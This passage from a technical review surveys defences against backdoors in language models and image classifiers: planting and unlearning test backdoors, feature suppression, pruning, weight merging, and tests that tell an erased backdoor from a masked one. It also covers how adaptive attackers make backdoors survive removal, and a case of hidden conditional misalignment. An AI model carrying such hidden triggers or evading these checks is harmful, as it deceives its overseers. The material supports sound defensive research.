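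Planting a backdoor can damage the model. The researchers tried several learning rates for seven backdoors, and the lowest installed none of them. At the study's standard rate, two of the resulting agents completed at most 4% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 62% and 77% at a lower rate. The ASR did not reflect this damage, so a defender needs to measure clean performance after planting as well as after unlearning.

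#### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can install more than one backdoor in case the defender removes some of them. The researchers installed two, three or four together and then planted a test backdoor, which erased the originals in 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56% for single backdoors. Most of the additional survivors were weakened or redirected.

Unlearning the test backdoor still worked well. It brought the ASR below 5% in 19 of 21 cases, and one original backdoor survived.

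The researchers also tried directly unlearning one of the attacker's own backdoors, which a defender could do only after discovering its trigger. This disabled 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models. Unlearning a backdoor triggered by internet addresses affected the others least, and in one model it left another backdoor working on 100% of triggered inputs. Finding and removing one backdoor therefore does not guarantee that the others are disabled.

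### When the defender knows the attacker's goal

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) gives the test backdoor the same target behaviour as the unknown one. Its main experiments concern backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. The defender plants the test backdoor using 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Another 200 requests without the word are paired with refusals, so that the model keeps its general habit of refusing. To make the model unlearn the test backdoor, the defender fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with refusals.

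The results for Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, were as follows.

| Trigger of the unknown backdoor | ASR at the start | ASR after planting | ASR after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 81% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 92% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 80% | 2% |

In two other models of about the same size, the final attack success rate was between 0% and 3%. The whole procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The helpfulness score stayed about the same or rose slightly in Llama but fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 in Mistral.

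Planting a test backdoor had almost no effect on the unknown backdoor here, but it erased more than half of the backdoors in the agents. One likely reason is that the test backdoor triggered the same behaviour as the unknown one. In the agent experiments, it triggered a different action, which could replace the original.

The experiment does not show how much the planting step contributes. Fine-tuning on refusals alone, without the word "BadMagic", left attack success rates of 58%, 88% and 24% for the three triggers, so the full method clearly does better. But no run skipped planting and trained directly on refusals containing "BadMagic". Such training might teach the model to refuse harmful requests regardless of any odd text around them.

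#### When the goals differ

The method largely failed when the test backdoor had a different goal from the unknown one. Iwahana and colleagues planted a test backdoor that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Unlearning the insult reduced the unknown backdoor's attack success rate from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, but the rate stayed at about 83% in Mistral.

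A defender could plant one test backdoor for each goal an attacker might have. This would cover common goals such as harmful compliance, but the possible goals are unlimited because a language model can produce any text or command. Each test backdoor also adds computation and could reduce performance on clean inputs.

### Why unlearning can transfer

#### Similar changes inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers called activations. Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger changes these numbers. If h_ℓ(x) is the activation at layer ℓ for the prompt x, the average change caused by trigger t is

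c_ℓ(t) = average over x of [ h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x) ].

They then calculated the cosine similarity of the changes caused by two triggers, where 1 means the same direction. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles. For triggers of different types, it was still high, at about 0.6 to 0.8.

The activations might be similar only because both triggers lead to the same kind of answer. To test this, the researchers used a string of text that makes a model answer harmful requests without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where both triggers and the string produced similar answers, the changes caused by the two backdoors resembled each other more than either resembled the change caused by the string. The similarity also stayed high on four prompts where the backdoors produced different answers. These samples are small, and the correlation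 does not prove that the shared changes make unlearning transfer.

#### Eight backdoors in one model

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied transfer between backdoors with different goals. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each contained eight backdoors in four pairs:

- switch to French or to German
- describe something positive or something negative
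- write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- write in capitals or in lower case.

Each backdoor was unlearned separately by continuing to train the model on ordinary text. About 1% of the examples contained that backdoor's trigger, followed by a normal continuation. The 20 training steps included only about 200 triggered examples.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also disabled the French one. Unlearning "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. They usually still worked nearly every time after the model unlearned a backdoor from another pair.

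All eight backdoors kept working in a control run that used the same kind of text without any triggers. This is good evidence that the transfer came from unlearning and not from forgetting during ordinary training, a possibility the agent experiments could not rule out.

The researchers then asked whether transfer happens when two unlearning runs change the model in similar ways. For each component of the model, they measured how far its activation moved on inputs with trigger b. Let d_b be the list of these distances after unlearning backdoor b itself, and d_a the list after unlearning another backdoor a. The difference between the two runs is

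D(a, b) = Σ | d_a − d_b |,

added up over all components. If unlearning French moved three components by 5, 1 and 0, and unlearning German moved them by 4, 1 and 1, D would be 2.

The remaining ASR tended to be lower when D was smaller, with a rank correlation between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models (1 would mean identical rankings). The ASR usually stayed high until D fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

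This result supports the explanation less than the correlation suggests. Once a backdoor stops working, the model computes an ordinary answer, so its activations should resemble those after direct unlearning, whatever disabled the backdoor. D also compares only how far each component moved, not in which direction. A defender cannot calculate D for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger.

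#### Would a real attacker's backdoor share enough?

The three studies appear to disagree about whether unlearning transfers between backdoors with different goals. It almost always did in the agents, sometimes did in Bouger and colleagues' models, and mostly did not in Iwahana and colleagues' test with the insult.

Similarities among the researchers' backdoors could explain this. Every backdoor in the agents made the agent announce that it had detected a trigger and then carry out a fixed task. Unlearning could disable this shared routine even though the tasks differed. Bouger and colleagues used triggers that were all made of three unusual words, and they acknowledge that the models may only have learned to ignore triggers of that form. A backdoor planted by someone else might not share a routine or trigger form with the defender's own.

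In one small test of this, the researchers replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, though unlearning the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. Transfer between this pair had not been especially strong before the change, so the test is inconclusive.

Bouger and colleagues got more encouraging results with a model called Gaperon. Its developers had planted French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues later added others, including a lower-case backdoor. Unlearning the lower-case backdoor also reduced the ASR of the French and German ones. This setup resembles that of a defender who receives a backdoored model and adds a test backdoor to it.

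The extra training lowered the performance of some models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 70.0% during planting and did not recover during unlearning.

### Comparing several backdoored copies

Jianwei Li and Jung-Eun Kim presented a related method at the ICLR conference in 2026. Kim and colleagues, who call it BD-VAX, tested it against NEEDLE. It uses several test backdoors to locate the parts of the model that backdoors tend to use:

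1. Make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different known backdoor in each.
2. Compare the weights of the copies with those of a version without the planted backdoors.
3. Look for groups of weights that changed in the same way in many copies.
4. Suppress those groups in the suspect model.
5. Fine-tune the model briefly to repair any damage.

Comparing the copies helps because each planted backdoor also causes changes specific to its trigger. These should differ from copy to copy, so changes shared across copies are more likely to belong to a general backdoor mechanism. The defender doesn't need the unknown backdoor's trigger or a trusted clean model, but the method assumes that the unknown backdoor uses the same mechanism as the planted ones.

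Kim and colleagues tried the method on two models with 4 billion parameters. The attacks made the models insult the user, refuse harmless requests or insert a secret key into code.

| Method | Average ASR, Gemma 3 | Average ASR, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| BD-VAX | 37.6% | 27.8% |

On average, BD-VAX did much better than clean fine-tuning, and scores on ordinary tasks rose slightly, but results varied widely between attacks. For one attack that inserted a secret key into Qwen's code, only NEEDLE reduced the ASR below 74%. The researchers who ran this comparison were promoting a rival method, and the inventors of BD-VAX might have gotten better results with other settings.

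### Training the model to withstand internal changes

In another group of methods, the defender disturbs the model's internal activations and trains it to behave well anyway, without trying to imitate the backdoor. When the defender chooses the disturbance to cause the most harm, the method is called latent adversarial training. I-BAU is similar but disturbs the pixels of an image instead.

BEEAR is a version for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It alternates between two steps:

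1. Find a change δ to the activations of one middle layer that makes the model start its answer to a harmful request with "Sure".
2. Adjust the weights so that the model gives a safe answer even when δ is present.

Here δ stands in for the effect of the unknown trigger. The defender has to know what kind of behaviour to look for, because the first step is a search for a particular kind of answer.

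A defender can use CROW without knowing the target behaviour. The method is based on the idea that activations change fairly smoothly from one layer to the next in normal use, and that a trigger disrupts this. The defender fine-tunes the model with an added penalty that grows when activations in neighbouring layers point in different directions. The training also adds small disturbances to the input so that the model learns to stay consistent when disrupted.

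Iwahana and colleagues compared both methods with their own on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Planting and unlearning | 1% | 7% | 2% |

When BEEAR achieved its best result, it also reduced the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The researchers mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might improve both methods.

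CROW's results also vary from model to model. In Kim and colleagues' tests, it reduced the average ASR to 5% in Gemma but only to 63% in Qwen. In Gemma, however, it also lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about 15% and raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered by about 20 percentage points.

### Suppressing features that backdoors share

If different backdoors use the same internal mechanism, a defender might be able to switch it off directly. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues looked for such a mechanism with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once.

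They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one, and noted which features differed most. They did this for three kinds of backdoor in Qwen3-8B and found five features that ranked near the top for at least two of them. They then suppressed each feature while the model was running, which is a form of activation steering. The table shows how much suppressing each of the two most effective features reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of four other backdoors.

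| Backdoor | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | 44% | 100% |
| Give harmful advice to users in one country | 79% | 81% |
| Misjudge sentiment, installed by fine-tuning | 96% | 0% |
| Misjudge sentiment, installed by editing weights | 42% | 5% |

The features had not come from these four backdoors, so the transfer is evidence of a shared mechanism. But the method has three problems as a defence against an unknown backdoor.

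No single feature worked for every backdoor, and a defender without triggered inputs cannot tell which feature to suppress. The backdoor that the attacker installed by editing weights was also much harder to stop.

Whether to suppress or amplify features also depends on the backdoor. One backdoor made the model refuse to answer unless the prompt contained a password. Suppressing the features had no effect on it, and the model answered normally only when the researchers amplified them. But amplifying a feature can set off other backdoors. Amplifying one feature made the model produce the wrong sentiment on 89% of prompts that contained no trigger.

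A simpler kind of steering was no more reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues took the average difference between activations on triggered and clean prompts for one backdoor, and subtracted it from the activations of models with other backdoors. This reduced the attack success rate of the refusal backdoor by 77%, but had almost no effect on either sentiment backdoor.

Suppression can also weaken a model's safety training. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the internal direction linked to a backdoor overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, deleting the backdoor's direction without protecting refusals increased the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points.

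#### Deleting a few neurons

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called DeCNIP. It first searches for words that act like the trigger by making the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless. It then identifies the neurons that these words affect most and deletes about 0.1% of the model's neurons.

In tests on six models, DeCNIP cut the attack success rate by more than 95% and kept about 97% of ordinary performance. A 95% cut would lower a 70% success rate to 3.5%.

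DeCNIP's search works only if the backdoor responds to words other than the exact trigger. Li and colleagues found that backdoors often do, since variants made by splitting up the original trigger also activated them. An attacker could try to prevent this by training the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* reported that adversarial training had this effect by accident. DeCNIP also starts from harmful requests, so it is better suited to backdoors that make the model comply with such requests than to those that make it steal data during an ordinary task.

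### Merging with a clean model

A defender who has a clean model of the same design can average its weights with those of the suspect model:

merged weights = (1 − λ) × suspect weights + λ × clean weights,

where λ is between 0 and 1. A larger λ dilutes the backdoor more, but also dilutes whatever else the suspect model has learned. The *Lethe* result described earlier came from merging combined with other steps.

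The defender can merge models without knowing the trigger or the target behaviour, but must trust the clean model. If the clean model can do the job, the defender could use it instead. Merging is therefore most useful when the suspect model has a valuable skill that the clean one lacks, and the defender has to check that the merged model keeps that skill.

### How demanding the tests were

Most of these methods have succeeded against known types of attack in fairly small models. The table compares the conditions of the main tests.

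| Method | Did the attacker adapt to the defence? | Triggers | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting and unlearning in agents | No | Location, internet address, language and tone | 8 billion parameters |
| Planting and unlearning with the same goal | No | Random string, style and sentence structure | 8 billion for a model received from someone else |
| Unlearning one of eight backdoors | No | Three unusual words, with one test of emojis | 8 billion |
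| BD-VAX, in Kim and colleagues' main tests | No | Two types | 4 billion |
| BEEAR and CROW, in Iwahana and colleagues' tests | No | Random string, style and sentence structure | 8 billion |

Iwahana and colleagues also report final attack success rates of 0% to 3% in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. In those tests, however, the defender controlled the training and planted the test backdoor while the attacker's poisoned data was taking effect, which someone who downloads a finished model cannot do. Mahmoud and colleagues also studied models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they needed prompts containing triggers to find the shared features.

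The lack of adaptive attackers is a more serious gap than model size, because planting and unlearning depends on the unknown backdoor having similar internal effects to a typical test backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues both point out that someone could design a backdoor without this similarity. The LessWrong forum post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* took a step toward this by training backdoored models to have the same activations on triggered inputs as a clean model. The goal was to make the backdoors harder to detect, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would also survive unlearning.

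An attacker can also rehearse the defence by planting and unlearning test backdoors in a copy of their own model, checking whether their original backdoor survives, and retraining the model until it does. Of the earlier defences, *GARD* was tested against an attacker who rehearsed against it, and *Plato's Form* against attackers who knew its strategy. A similar test of planting and unlearning would need an attacker who can practise on many test backdoors without knowing which one the defender will choose.

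## Testing whether a backdoor is gone or only suppressed

Researchers usually judge a removal method by the attack success rate (ASR) immediately after treatment. A rate near zero shows that the original trigger no longer produces the target behaviour, but the model may still contain a link between the two that is too weak to determine its answer.

In an image classifier that chooses the class with the highest score, the attacker's class might score 6 points below the winner on an ordinary image. If the trigger adds 10 points to the attacker's class, that class wins by 4. A treatment that halves the trigger's effect leaves the attacker's class 1 point short on triggered images, so the attack success rate falls from 100% to zero. But anything that adds slightly more than 1 point, such as a little further training or a small change to the trigger, restores the backdoor. A model that never had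 the backdoor would need more than 6 extra points to choose the attacker's class.

### Three outcomes behind a low ASR

| Outcome | What remains in the model | How a tester can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | No link between the trigger and the target behaviour | The backdoor returns no faster than in a model that never had it |
| Recognised but not acted on | The model still distinguishes triggered inputs but behaves normally | The trigger changes other parts of the output, or the internal activity |
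| Masked | The link is still there, but the usual test does not activate it | The backdoor returns after slight retraining, with an altered trigger or in a different context |

These outcomes can overlap, since a model that still recognises a trigger may also be easier to retrain.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* shows that a model can still recognize a trigger after it stops acting on it. After the unlearning runs that taught agents to decline the harmful action, the three models with published recognition figures still announced the test trigger every time, while the ASR fell to about zero. In the study, an original backdoor counted as erased if its action followed at most 5% of triggered inputs and its trigger did not set off the test backdoor's action instead. This definition requires no reactivation test, so the erased group may include masked backdoors.

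Masking can also happen without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Earlier work had found that this training also makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, the models could pass the standard test questions but still give harmful answers when the prompt resembled the coding data, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string.

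A related experiment mixed the two kinds of data in one round of training. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of them when the prompt included the coding format. Nobody planted this condition on purpose, but a defender who checked such a model only with standard questions would wrongly conclude that the behaviour had gone.

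### Retraining cleaned image classifiers

One way to tell an erased backdoor from a masked one is to teach it to the model again with very little data and see how quickly it returns. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, did this with image classifiers:

1. Plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data.
2. Clean the classifier with an existing method, such as ANP, I-BAU, FT-SAM or FST.
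3. Assemble 1,000 training images, a few of which contain the trigger and have the attacker's label.
4. Retrain the cleaned classifier on these images for five epochs (passes through the data), then measure the ASR again.

The number of triggered images was less than 1% of the number of triggered images in the original training. For CIFAR-10, where 2,500 of the 50,000 training images (5%) were poisoned, that means fewer than 25.

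Any network can learn a backdoor if it sees enough triggered examples, so the test needs a comparison. Min and colleagues used two classifiers for this, one that had never had a backdoor and one cleaned by "exact purification". Exact purification requires knowing the trigger, because it means fine-tuning on images that contain the real trigger but have correct labels.

The ordinary cleaning methods had all produced a low attack success rate (ASR), but retraining undid much of that protection in every case. ANP and FST were two of the best methods, yet the average ASR of classifiers cleaned with them rose back to about 82% and 85%, respectively. The ASR stayed low for the clean classifiers and the exactly purified ones. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, the average ASR after exact purification rose only from 1.3% to 2.2%. Every classifier received the same kind of retraining, so the ordinary methods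 had most likely left part of the backdoor in place.

The retraining data contained the trigger, which clean data would not, so the result does not mean that a cleaned classifier will recover its backdoor in normal use. The danger is greatest when an attacker can contribute to later training data, for example when a company regularly retrains its classifier on images that customers submit.

### Reactivation through the input

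An attacker who cannot retrain the defender's model may still be able to change its inputs. Min and colleagues trained a small network to produce, for each image, a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. They designed the patterns to make the cleaned classifier give the same outputs as its retrained copy. Adding the patterns to triggered images raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by about 66 percentage points. Patterns made for one cleaning method also had some effect on classifiers cleaned by other methods, with an average ASR of 32%. An attacker may therefore succeed without knowing which method the defender chose.

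The first version of these patterns also fooled classifiers that had never had a backdoor. Ordinary adversarial examples do the same, so fooling a classifier with an altered input doesn't prove that a backdoor has survived. Min and colleagues then penalized patterns that worked on an exactly purified classifier. The final patterns had little effect on clean classifiers or on images without the trigger.

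*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) instead looked for one small change to the trigger that would work on every image. It tested nine attacks and eight defences on image classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The altered triggers activated backdoors that the original triggers no longer activated, even when the attacker could only query the model.

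### Why the backdoors returned so easily

Min and colleagues explain their results by how far cleaning moves a classifier from its backdoored state. Let W₀ be the weights of the backdoored classifier and W₁ the weights after cleaning. The classifiers on the straight line between them have weights

W(t) = (1 − t) W₀ + t W₁,

where t runs from 0 (backdoored) to 1 (cleaned). The researchers measured the ASR at points along this line.

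When a little over half of the mixture came from the backdoored weights, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% for the ordinary methods but stayed at or below 2% for exact purification. With exact purification, it rose only when the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. Retraining therefore has to change the weights of an ordinarily cleaned classifier less than those of an exactly purified one before the backdoor works again.

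The measurement supports this account, but a defender who used it alone as proof of removal could be misled. Reordering the units inside a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights greatly without changing any of the network's answers. A masked backdoor would then seem far from the original along the straight line, even though retraining would restore it just as easily.

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose is PAM, or Path-Aware Minimization, mentioned earlier. PAM first uses another tool, BTI, to construct images that approximate the unknown trigger, and gives them correct labels. At each training step, it moves a short distance from the current weights W back towards the backdoored ones, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to W:

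W ← W − η ∇L( W + ρ d / ‖d‖ ), where d = W₀ − W.

Here L is the loss on the clean and constructed images, η is the learning rate and ρ is the length of the backward step. The backdoor is stronger at the point where PAM calculates the gradient, so training continues to act against it even after the ASR of the current weights reaches zero.

The table shows averages over three or four attacks that poisoned 5% of the training data.

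| Dataset | Clean accuracy before PAM | Clean accuracy after PAM | ASR after PAM and retraining | ASR after exact purification and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 92.7% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.8% | 75.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 73.1% | 68.2% | 7.5% | 0.9% |

PAM came close to exact purification on the two CIFAR datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet it lost about five points of accuracy, and one attack's success rate rose back to 14.3%. A longer backward step makes the backdoor harder to restore but lowers accuracy, so the defender has to choose the step length, ρ, by watching clean accuracy. PAM also depends on BTI producing a useful approximation of the trigger. Fine-tuning on BTI's images without the backward step gave much weaker protection against retraining.

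### Reactivation tests on language models

Min and colleagues left generative models to future work. The closest later test with a backdoor is in Yang, Zhou and colleagues' *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a language model that also takes images, with backdoors that made it write "you have been hacked lol" when an image contained the trigger. After cleaning the model, they retrained it on 10 to 500 poisoned examples.

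Models cleaned by Fine-Pruning or by CLP, another pruning method, regained a high attack success rate (ASR) with as few as 50 examples. The ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify, the researchers' own method. OrthoPurify compares the changes fine-tuning made to the suspect weights with the changes from a few steps of clean fine-tuning. It then deletes the directions of change that appear only in the suspect model. The other cleaning methods they measured left at least 93% of the weight change along these directions, by squared size, which would explain why the backdoor returned quickly.

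The comparison did not include a model that had never had the backdoor. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the backdoor's return was recovery and how much was new learning. Language models can learn a backdoor from little data, as Souly and colleagues found with 250 poisoned documents, so 50 examples might be enough to install this one in a clean model.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a similar test to text-only models trained to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Retraining restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material in models trained with one method, and 30 points in models trained with a variant of it. Some other models recovered very little, but only because the forgetting procedure had ruined their general behaviour. Resistance to retraining is therefore good evidence of removal only if the model still works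 well on ordinary tasks.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full test for backdoors in a text-only language model, with both a clean model and an exactly purified one for comparison.

### Traces inside a treated model

Testers can also look for signs of the backdoor in a model's internal activity. Zhu, Liang and Wu did this with a score that is 1 for the backdoored classifier and 0 for a clean one. In each layer, they selected the units that responded most to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images between pairs of classifiers. If S_D is the similarity between the treated and backdoored classifiers, and S_C the similarity between the clean and backdoored ones, then

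score = average over layers of (S_D − S_C) / (1 − S_C).

A layer with S_D = 0.85 and S_C = 0.25 would contribute 0.8. The researchers found high scores in treated classifiers whose attack success rate was close to zero. The calculation requires the trigger and a clean classifier, so a defender can use it only on a backdoor planted for testing.

#### Traces in an agent that behaved normally

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports a different kind of trace, found with the J-lens, a tool that estimates which words the activity at each layer is pushing the model to write next. The researchers applied it to an agent that transferred money when the user's internet address was in a certain range. Before treatment, words about the trigger dominated the J-lens output for layers 24 to 35.

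The researchers then planted a test backdoor triggered by a formal tone, and unlearned it. When they gave the agent the trigger again, it carried on with the user's task. Words for the normal reply now dominated the final layers, but words related to the trigger still appeared among the ten strongest candidates at intermediate layers.

This suggests that the treatment changed what the agent did without removing everything it had learned about the backdoor. It does not show that the agent would transfer money again, or that a few examples would restore the behaviour. The traces may not mean that the agent recognised the original trigger. Before treatment, similar words were also prominent when the address was ordinary and the agent behaved normally, so the traces might reflect a general habit from the backdoor training.

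The tool could also have contributed. The original J-lens uses about 1,000 examples of ordinary pretraining text, but the researchers built theirs from 64 to 160 examples of backdoor and cleaning data, which may make words about triggers more likely to appear. The published comparison also covers only one treated agent.

#### When a probe finds nothing

Failing to find a trace of a backdoor inside the network is also weak evidence that it is gone. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined the backdoor in Gaperon that switches the output from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal travels in a direction at right angles to the one that normally represents French. Probes, simple classifiers trained to identify the language from the model's activity, labelled the triggered text as English through most of the later layers,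 so a defender who relied on them would have missed a working backdoor.

Changing the suspected trace and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence that the backdoor depends on it than a correlation does. In tests of OrthoPurify on six attacks, deleting the directions it had identified reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero every time, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions left average ASRs of 37% to 71%. The identified directions were therefore important to the backdoor.

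### A protocol with planted test backdoors

All the reactivation tests above use the trigger, so a defender cannot run them on an unknown backdoor. Instead, the defender can plant backdoors with known triggers and use the tests to measure how often the removal method fails on them.

1. **Define the population.** List the trigger types, target behaviours, planting methods and strengths to cover, and how often each should occur. Draw combinations from this list at random.
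2. **Measure each new trigger before planting it.** The suspect model may already respond to it.
3. **Plant each backdoor in its own copy of the suspect model.** Record the ASR, false triggering rate and clean performance. Decide in advance what counts as a successful planting, and report the failures.
4. **Apply the removal method unchanged.** Use the same data, learning rate and number of steps for every copy.
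5. **Measure the result.** Record the same three quantities again, and check whether the trigger now causes some other unwanted behaviour.
6. **Try to reactivate the backdoor.** Retrain on a few triggered examples, alter the trigger, and use prompts that resemble the data used for planting.
7. **Repeat the reactivation attempts on a control.** Use a copy that went through the same removal but never contained that test backdoor.
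8. **Count the survivors.** Apply limits for the ASR before and after reactivation that the defender set before starting.

The second step matters because triggers can overlap. Iwahana and colleagues chose "BadMagic" as the trigger for their test backdoor in a Llama model whose unknown trigger was a random string. Before they planted the test backdoor, adding "BadMagic" to harmful requests already produced harmful answers 33% of the time, compared with 5% without any trigger, so it would have been wrong to attribute that 33% to the test backdoor.

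In the first step, testing many target behaviours is as important as testing many triggers. For example, a defender who tested the method of Bouger and colleagues only on backdoors that switch the language would have missed its weakness against backdoors that output fixed sentences.

The defender should also vary the strength of the planted backdoors, measuring it by the backdoor loss as well as the attack success rate (ASR). The defender should use a separate set of planted backdoors to choose the removal method's settings, such as the learning rate. Otherwise, the defender could adjust the method until it happened to remove the backdoors in the test.

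#### Removal methods that plant their own backdoor

If a removal method plants a backdoor and then unlearns it, the defender must test the method on different backdoors, because unlearning the planted one can leave the attacker's in place. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) found this in a retriever, the part of a search system that selects documents. The researchers trained the retriever to prefer one document whenever a test trigger appeared, then trained it to unlearn this preference. On 512 training pairs, the rate at which the retriever chose that document rose to 100% and fell back to 0%, but the attacker's original backdoor persisted.

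#### What to compare with what

The control copy in the seventh step substitutes for a clean model, which most recipients do not have. It may contain the attacker's unknown backdoor, but that does not matter when looking for remains of the test backdoor. Suppose 25 triggered examples raise the ASR to 80% in the treated copy. If the same examples raise it to 5% in the control, the removal left much of the test backdoor behind. If they raise it to 78%, the model can learn this backdoor quickly, and the test cannot distinguish removal from masking. The defender should then try fewer examples.

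Both copies must receive the same mixture of triggered and clean data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples that fail to install a backdoor on their own can install one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples help the model learn that the trigger determines which behavior to produce. A test that uses only triggered examples could therefore miss a backdoor that would return under more realistic training.

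Compressing, pruning or fine-tuning a network can activate some dormant behaviours. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) found that an unlearning step did this in image classifiers. The defender must therefore test the exact version they will deploy.

### How many backdoors to plant

Suppose a share s of the backdoors in the population would survive the removal. If the defender draws n of them independently, the chance that none survives is (1 − s)^n. After a test with no survivors, the 95% upper bound on s is the value that makes this chance 5%:

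s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 59, the bound is 4.95%. If 5% or more of the population could survive, a defender who drew 59 backdoors would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no survivors. To lower the bound to 1%, the defender needs to draw 299 backdoors and see no survivors. The bound is approximately 3/n.

A test in which a few backdoors survive can still support the same bound, but it must include more backdoors. The defender must choose the number in advance rather than add backdoors until the result looks good.

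| Survivors in the test | Backdoors needed for a 5% bound | Backdoors needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The computing time depends on the removal method. Iwahana and colleagues' procedure takes nine minutes, so 299 repetitions would take about 45 hours on one graphics processor. Planting the test backdoors and trying to reactivate them would take more time.

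Most published tests are too small to support such strong statements. The 21 successes in 22 agent runs described earlier give an observed failure rate of 4.5%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 20%, even if the runs were independent.

#### Independence

The formula assumes independent random draws. Planting 59 backdoors in one copy of the model would not satisfy this, because removing one can disable others, and neither would using 59 variations on a single phrase. The agent experiments used nine triggers and seven harmful actions. These allow only 63 combinations, so some must have recurred among the 100 experiments in which the test backdoor was successfully installed. Results from the same original backdoor are likely to resemble each other, and 100 such results contain less information than 100 independent ones.

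Testing more inputs does not make up for testing too few backdoors. Iwahana and colleagues measured each attack success rate (ASR) on 99 harmful requests. If none of the 99 succeeds, the 95% upper bound on that backdoor's ASR is 3.0%, and if one succeeds it is 4.7%. These bounds apply only to the trigger tested and do not estimate how many other backdoors would survive.

An overall bound can also hide a weakness against one type of trigger. If only 15 of the 59 backdoors have style triggers and none of those 15 survives, the upper bound for style triggers alone is about 18%. A defender particularly concerned about one type of trigger should plant at least 59 backdoors with that type.

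### Why the bound does not cover an adaptive attacker

The bound applies to backdoors drawn at random from the population the defender defined. If that population contains no backdoors made by editing weights, the bound does not cover them, however many others the defender tests.

Even when limited to that list, an adaptive attacker chooses a design deliberately rather than at random. Suppose the population contains 10,000 designs and the removal method fails against only one. A random sample of 59 has a 99.4% chance of missing it, and the true survival rate of 0.01% is well within the bound. But an attacker who finds that design can use it every time, so removal always fails for whoever receives the attacker's model.

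Cui and colleagues observed this difference in practice. Clean fine-tuning almost eliminated two of their three simple backdoors, but the backdoors they had optimised to persist survived it. Testing only the simple kind would have understated what a capable attacker could do.

Defenders can separately test a removal method against adaptive attacks by giving a team its full details and asking them to build a backdoor that survives it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues did a limited version of this with OrthoPurify. Their attacker trained the backdoor with a penalty that pushed the backdoor's weight changes towards the directions used in clean fine-tuning. With a weak penalty, the backdoor worked on at least 93% of triggered inputs before the defence, but OrthoPurify removed it. With a stronger penalty, the backdoor worked on at most 5.5% of triggered inputs even without a defence.

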